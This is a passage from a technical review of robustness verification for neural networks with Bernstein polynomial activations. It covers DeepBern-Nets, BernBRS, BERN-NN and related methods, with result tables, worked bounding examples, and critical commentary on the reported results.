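In *DeepBern-Nets*, Khedr and Shoukry (2023) designed networks that use these properties. Each hidden neuron has its own Bernstein coefficients, learned along with its weights, and stores the interval on which those coefficients apply. At each training step, the program starts from the range of the inputs, such as 0 to 1 for pixels, and passes bounds forward one layer at a time. Interval arithmetic bounds the weighted sums, and the smallest and largest coefficients bound each activation.

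To verify a small box around one image, the program repeats this pass starting from the box. At each neuron, it uses de Casteljau's algorithm to cut the stored interval down to the range the neuron can receive, and reads off the new coefficients. Khedr and Shoukry call this method Bern-IBP.

The verifier never uses the composite degree of the network. One CIFAR-10 network has seven hidden layers of degree 10, so its scores have degree 10 million, but the verifier only handles lists of 11 coefficients. Tracking the bounds during training increases training time by 20% to 500%, depending on the degree and the size of the network.

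Khedr and Shoukry first compared Bern-IBP with ordinary interval propagation, which does not use the Bernstein properties. The table lists average lower bounds on the smallest margin for convolutional networks on MNIST.

| Activation degree | ε | Ordinary intervals | Bern-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 3.25 | 6.44 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −23.75 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.001 | −109 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −1,780 | −0.33 |
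| 6 | 0.001 | −2,430 | 7.05 |
| 6 | 0.01 | overflow | 1.13 |

Ordinary intervals get dramatically worse as the degree rises. Bern-IBP does not, at least at these radii.

They then measured how many test images Bern-IBP could certify on networks trained against adversarial attacks. The last column is the percentage of images that survived an attack, which is an upper bound on the percentage any sound verifier can certify.

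| Dataset and degree | Parameters | Test accuracy | ε | Certified | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 | 190,426 | 97.2% | 0.01 | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| | | | 0.03 | 72.1% | 92.5% |
| | | | 0.1 | 65.2% | 75.3% |
| MNIST, 2 | 905,882 | 97.1% | 0.01 | 80.2% | 95.4% |
| | | | 0.03 | 56.5% | 90.6% |
| | | | 0.1 | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 258,626 | 46.8% | 1/255 | 27.7% | 33.5% |
| | | | 2/255 | 33.5% | 35.8% |
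| CIFAR-10, 4 | 1,235,994 | 54.7% | 1/255 | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| | | | 2/255 | 14.7% | 36.7% |

The reported verification times range from 1.4 to 4.5 seconds, and ordinary intervals certified nothing in any row. These are good results for a method that needs so little computation, though the CIFAR-10 networks are not very accurate.

Two of the networks have a higher certified percentage at a larger radius. This can't happen if the same trained network is tested at both radii, because if Bern-IBP certifies a box, it also certifies every smaller box around the same image. Presumably Khedr and Shoukry trained a separate network for each radius, but they do not explain the increase.

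A verifier this fast can also run during training. Certified training adds a penalty based on the worst scores that the bounds allow, so the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. Khedr and Shoukry trained six architectures this way, with up to 2.97 million parameters, on two datasets with two radii each. This gave 24 comparisons with the best results from a benchmark of ReLU networks with the same architectures.

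The Bernstein networks did better on fully connected architectures than on convolutional ones. They won 11 of 12 comparisons and tied the other on the three fully connected architectures, but won two, tied two and lost eight on the three convolutional ones. Their largest loss was on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where they scored 72% against 87%. Khedr and Shoukry describe the results as state of the art in the 2023 preprint of *DeepBern-Nets*. In the 2024 conference version, they add that they do not claim the best results on these datasets, and that such results usually take much longer training.

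### What intervals forget

Passing only intervals to the next layer loses information, even when the bounds on every neuron are exact. Suppose two neurons take the same input z, which lies between 0 and 1. One outputs z² and the other outputs z. The margin is z² − z + 0.3, so its true minimum is 0.05.

The Bernstein coefficients are 0, 0, 1 for z² and 0, ½, 1 for z, and they give the exact range of both neurons, from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic then combines the lowest value of z² with the highest value of z, although no single z produces both, and gives a lower bound of −0.7. Splitting the input tightens the bound slowly, and it takes 21 equal pieces to make the bound positive on all of them.

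If the verifier instead subtracts the coefficients before taking the minimum, it obtains coefficients of 0, −½, 0 and a bound of −0.2. Splitting the input interval once at its midpoint then makes the bound exact. It therefore helps to keep some record of how each neuron depends on the input.

### Linear bounds and splitting in BernBRS

*BernBRS*, a later method for the same type of network, bounds each neuron above and below with a straight line. It solves a more general problem. Given a box of inputs and a target for the outputs, it approximates the set of inputs that reach the target, called the backward reachable set. It returns an inner set, whose inputs all reach the target, and an outer set, which contains every input that does. If the target is a positive margin and the inner set is the whole box, the network is robust on that box.

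A line has evenly spaced Bernstein coefficients, so subtracting it from an activation means subtracting two short lists of coefficients. The smallest and largest differences give the shifts that make the line bound the activation from below and above.

In the running example, over the same box of half-width 0.5 as in the previous section, the margin is t₂² − t₁² − 1, where t₂ = 4 + 3u + v ranges from 2 to 6 and t₁ = 1 + u + 2v from −0.5 to 2.5. On its interval, t₂² has the coefficients 4, 12, 36. The line through its endpoints has slope 8, and 8t₂ has the coefficients 16, 32, 48. The differences are −12, −20 and −12, so

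8t₂ − 20 ≤ t₂² ≤ 8t₂ − 12.

*BernBRS* also computes the differences on each half of the interval. Here, this raises the −20 to −16, the best possible value for this slope. The same steps for the other neuron give 2t₁ − 1 ≤ t₁² ≤ 2t₁ + 1.25.

Next comes back-substitution. Starting from the output, the method replaces each activation with its lines, then each t with its formula in the layer before, until only the input is left. For the example this gives

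11.75 + 22u + 4v ≤ margin ≤ 18 + 22u + 4v.

The lower bound has its minimum, −1.25, at the corner u = v = −0.5. The chord and the midpoint tangent gave the same value in the previous section.

Each neuron's two lines are parallel, so the final bounds are also parallel and a constant distance apart. This gap is the sum over all neurons of the vertical distance between the neuron's lines times the absolute value of its weight in the final bound. In the example, t₂² contributes 4 and t₁² contributes 2.25, which gives the gap of 6.25.

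In *BernBRS*, this sum determines where to split. Halving a neuron's range divides the distance between its lines by about four, which removes about three quarters of its contribution, or 3 for t₂. Halving an input's range narrows every neuron's range a little. Halving u would reduce the range of t₂ to ⅝ of its width and that of t₁ to ⅚. The contributions shrink with the squares of these factors, so this would remove 3.125 in total. Halving v would remove only 2.19. The rule therefore splits u. The lower bounds on the two halves are 1.19 and 9.69, so one split proves that the margin is positive on the whole box.

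Between rounds of bounding, the method works backwards from the target, narrowing each neuron's range to values that could still lead to it. This step inverts an activation if its Bernstein coefficients only increase or only decrease, which shows that the activation is monotonic over its input range.

With many inputs, *BernBRS* splits several neurons at once. The weighted sum that reaches a neuron is rarely near the ends of its range, because that would take extreme values of almost every input. For 1,024 inputs and random weights, the sum falls in the middle 9% of its range for all but about 0.006% of the input box's volume. Restricting p neurons to their middle ranges together produces at most 2p + 1 pieces, compared with 3ᵖ if every neuron were split three ways. One piece has all p neurons in their middle ranges, and the others are up to two tails for each neuron.

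This works well for measuring volume but is less useful for proving robustness. An adversarial example can lie in a tail of negligible volume, so a proof must cover the tails too.

### Results of BernBRS

The first experiment checked the method on random networks with two inputs, where a fine grid shows the true set. In 859 runs on networks with up to six layers and activation degrees up to 15, no tested point was inconsistent with the computed sets.

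The second experiment used fully connected image classifiers with activations of degree 9. With four hidden layers, their composite degree is 6,561. The true set was the part of the box where the margin exceeded its median over the box, so it filled about half the box. The inner ratio is the fraction of the true set's volume that the method certified.

Some of the networks were trained with limits on the slopes of the activations and on how unevenly each layer stretches its input, and the others had certified training. The table shows averages over three test images for networks with four hidden layers at ε = 8/255. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

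| Dataset | Width | Parameters | Inner ratio, limited slopes | Inner ratio, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 113,810 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MNIST | 500 | 1,169,010 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 345,943 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| GTSRB | 500 | 2,329,543 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 342,610 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 2,313,010 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

No run took more than 176 seconds. An earlier method, which uses linear bounds but splits only the inputs, certified nothing in the 108 runs, and in 105 of them its outer set was the whole box. It had the same time available and typically made about ten times as many splits.

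Surprisingly, certified training usually gave worse results. A likely reason is that the training radius was too small. The width-500 networks were trained for a radius of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the test radius. The only network in the table that did better with certified training was trained for a radius of 0.01.

These ratios are not certified accuracies and can't be compared directly with the percentages for DeepBern-Nets. An inner ratio of 0.48 means the method settled about half of the inputs it should have, on a question designed to have a boundary through the middle of the box. A typical robustness question is easier because the margin is usually well above zero on most of the box, but the method must settle every input in the box.

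### How much depth these networks need

The inner ratios also fall with depth, so it matters how deep a Bernstein network has to be. At a radius of 0.02 and with limited slopes, the ratios range from 0.73 to 0.84 for two hidden layers and from 0.61 to 0.77 for four.

*Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* argues that networks with Bernstein activations need few layers to approximate functions well. Its main theorem is that a network with s hidden layers of degree d can approximate a continuous function with an error proportional to how much the function can change over a distance of 1/dˢ. For ReLU networks, the corresponding distance shrinks only as a power of the width and depth.

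The theorem makes the very strong assumption that the network can represent the best approximating polynomial of degree dˢ. As the section on composition showed, a network with ten inputs would need at least 350 million weights to reach full dimension at degree 32. The rate comes from Jackson's theorem, a classical result about polynomials, and it carries over only to functions whose best approximations have the right layered structure.

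The experiments are more persuasive. They use two large collections of simulated particle collisions, HIGGS and SUSY, and the task is to separate rare events from background. On SUSY, a Bernstein network with five layers of 16 neurons and 2,226 parameters outperformed a ReLU network with 150 layers and 9.8 million parameters. On HIGGS, it took a larger Bernstein network, with 72,578 parameters, to outperform a ReLU network the size of the one used on SUSY.

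However, the comparison favors the Bernstein networks. For each ReLU architecture, it searches 240 Bernstein networks and picks the smallest one that does better, whatever its shape. It does not test whether a small ReLU network would also do better, and on HIGGS, going from 3.2 to 9.8 million parameters hardly improved the ReLU network. At the smallest architecture, the Bernstein networks needed about 20% more parameters than the ReLU networks.

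Replacing 150 layers with five removes many steps at which verification bounds can loosen. But the small SUSY network has activations of degree 9, so its composite degree is 59,049, and a function of that degree can curve sharply.

### Carrying polynomials through the layers

A verifier can pass polynomials in the network's inputs from layer to layer, which keeps more information than passing a pair of linear bounds. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) does this for ReLU networks. It stores each polynomial as a grid of Bernstein coefficients with one axis per input, and the smallest and largest coefficients bound the polynomial's values.

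In the running example, the margin over the box of half-width 0.5 has a 3 × 3 grid of Bernstein coefficients, the smallest of which is 2.75. This coefficient is in a corner of the grid, so it is the exact minimum of the margin, and the box does not need to be split.

A ReLU is not a polynomial, so *BERN-NN* encloses it between two polynomials. The upper polynomial's Bernstein coefficients are the values of the ReLU at evenly spaced points, and the lower polynomial is the upper one shifted down until it touches the ReLU at zero. On the interval from −6 to 10, the area between them is 60 for degree 1 (two parallel lines), 37.5 for degree 2 and 16.9 for degree 8.

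Composing a polynomial of degree d at every hidden layer gives degree dˢ after s layers, as in a polynomial network, so the grid has (dˢ + 1)ⁿ entries for n inputs. With ten inputs and two layers of squares, that is 9.8 million entries, compared with 1,001 monomials of degree at most 4, because the grid includes terms with every variable at its highest power. To limit this growth, *BERN-NN* replaces its polynomials with linear bounds every few layers, which loses some accuracy. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues report that it handles networks with over 1,000 neurons in under two minutes, but its running time climbs quickly beyond about seven inputs. They recommend it for control problems, which often have few inputs.

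*BERN-NN-IBF* (Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues) reduces memory use by storing the grid in an implicit form. The grid for a single product such as x₁²x₂³ is a product of short lists, one per variable, so the method stores only the lists. With ten variables and five numbers per list, this takes 50 numbers instead of 9.8 million. A general polynomial is a sum of such products, and squaring a sum of t products can give t(t + 1)/2 of them, so storage still grows with network depth.

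The lower quadratic can also be improved by choosing the one with the least area between it and the ReLU. Finding it is a linear program with only three candidate solutions. On the interval from −6 to 10, the best is (x² + 6x)/16, which reduces the enclosed area from 37.5 to 26.7.

A Taylor model is a polynomial of fixed maximum degree plus an interval that contains the error, including the error from dropping higher-degree terms. POLAR, a tool for verifying networks that control physical systems, passes Taylor models from layer to layer. It uses Bernstein polynomials for the ReLU because Taylor expansion needs derivatives and the ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

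Take two squaring neurons in a chain with input 1 + r, where r is between −0.1 and 0.1. The output is

(1 + r)⁴ = 1 + 4r + 6r² + 4r³ + r⁴.

With a degree limit of 2, the model keeps 1 + 4r + 6r² and adds an interval from −0.004 to 0.0041 for the last two terms. The result is sound and almost exact. If r ranges from −1 to 1 instead, the interval runs from −4 to 5 and the model is nearly useless. The error also passes through later layers. Since (P + e)² = P² + 2Pe + e², a squaring neuron in the next layer multiplies a small error e by about 2P, which is at most about 3 in the narrow case.

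### Certificates for polynomial stand-ins

People also train or fit a polynomial network to imitate another model, and verify that network instead. The certificate covers the original model only with a bound on the difference between their outputs over the whole region. If each of the polynomial network's scores is within δ of the original's throughout the region, their margins differ by at most 2δ. So if the polynomial network's margin stays above 2δ, the original's margin is positive.

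The cubic 0.98x − 0.22x³ from the first section differs from tanh by at most 0.0073 between −1 and 1. In a network with one hidden layer, replacing tanh with this cubic changes the margin by at most 0.0073 times the sum of the absolute weights from the hidden neurons to the margin, provided that every neuron's input stays between −1 and 1. For 100 neurons with weights of size 0.1, the change is at most 0.073. In a deeper network, each layer's errors pass through the next layer's weights, so this bound can grow quickly with depth.

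*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses a Bernstein network in place of a physical system, such as a water tank or a car engine, to look for flaws in the software that controls it. A program with k branches can follow kᴴ different paths in H time steps. RampoNN uses bounds on the network to discard whole groups of paths as safe, then focuses its search of the actual system model on the rest. This made finding flaws up to 98% faster.

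The method adds an error term to the network at every step and assumes the user supplies a bound on it. If that bound is wrong, the later search still rejects false alarms, because it runs the original model, but it can't recover a dangerous path that the tool has already discarded as safe.

*BernBRS* uses two approximations with no proven error bound. One is for the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, controlled by a network with one hidden layer of 128 Bernstein neurons. Because the simulator is not polynomial, the method linearizes each time step along a recorded run. Joining 20 steps gives a single network with 40 layers and a composite degree of 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹. The method still computed inner and outer approximations of the set of starting states from which the model falls over.

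Those sets describe the linear model. In four of the five recorded falls, the model strayed from the recorded path by at most 0.04 times the half-width of the smaller test box. In the fifth it strayed by up to 1.6 half-widths and so left the box. These measurements cover only the recorded paths. Elsewhere in the boxes, some of the model's state variables reached a million, far beyond any physical value. *BernBRS* also describes replaying the certified falls in the simulator, but does not report how many of the replays ended in a fall.

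The other stand-in approximates the last block and the classifier of TinyBERT, a small language model that here labels film reviews as positive or negative. It replaces the softmax with a Bernstein activation and gives the same label as TinyBERT on 99.2% of the test sentences. In each of 43 sentences, *BernBRS* varied only the 312 numbers that represent one word inside the model, letting each number move by one standard deviation.

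Of 21,619 candidate words, those that fell inside the boxes gave 6,321 substitutions. *BernBRS* proved that 6,320 of these do not change the stand-in's label. TinyBERT itself then kept its label on all 6,321, including one that replaced "brutal" with "ruthless" in a positive review.

The agreement is impressive, but it comes from testing, and *BernBRS* does not claim that the certificates hold for TinyBERT. When only one word can change, certificates for TinyBERT would add little, because running it on every candidate already settles the question for real words. They would matter more if several words could change at once, because there would soon be too many combinations to test.
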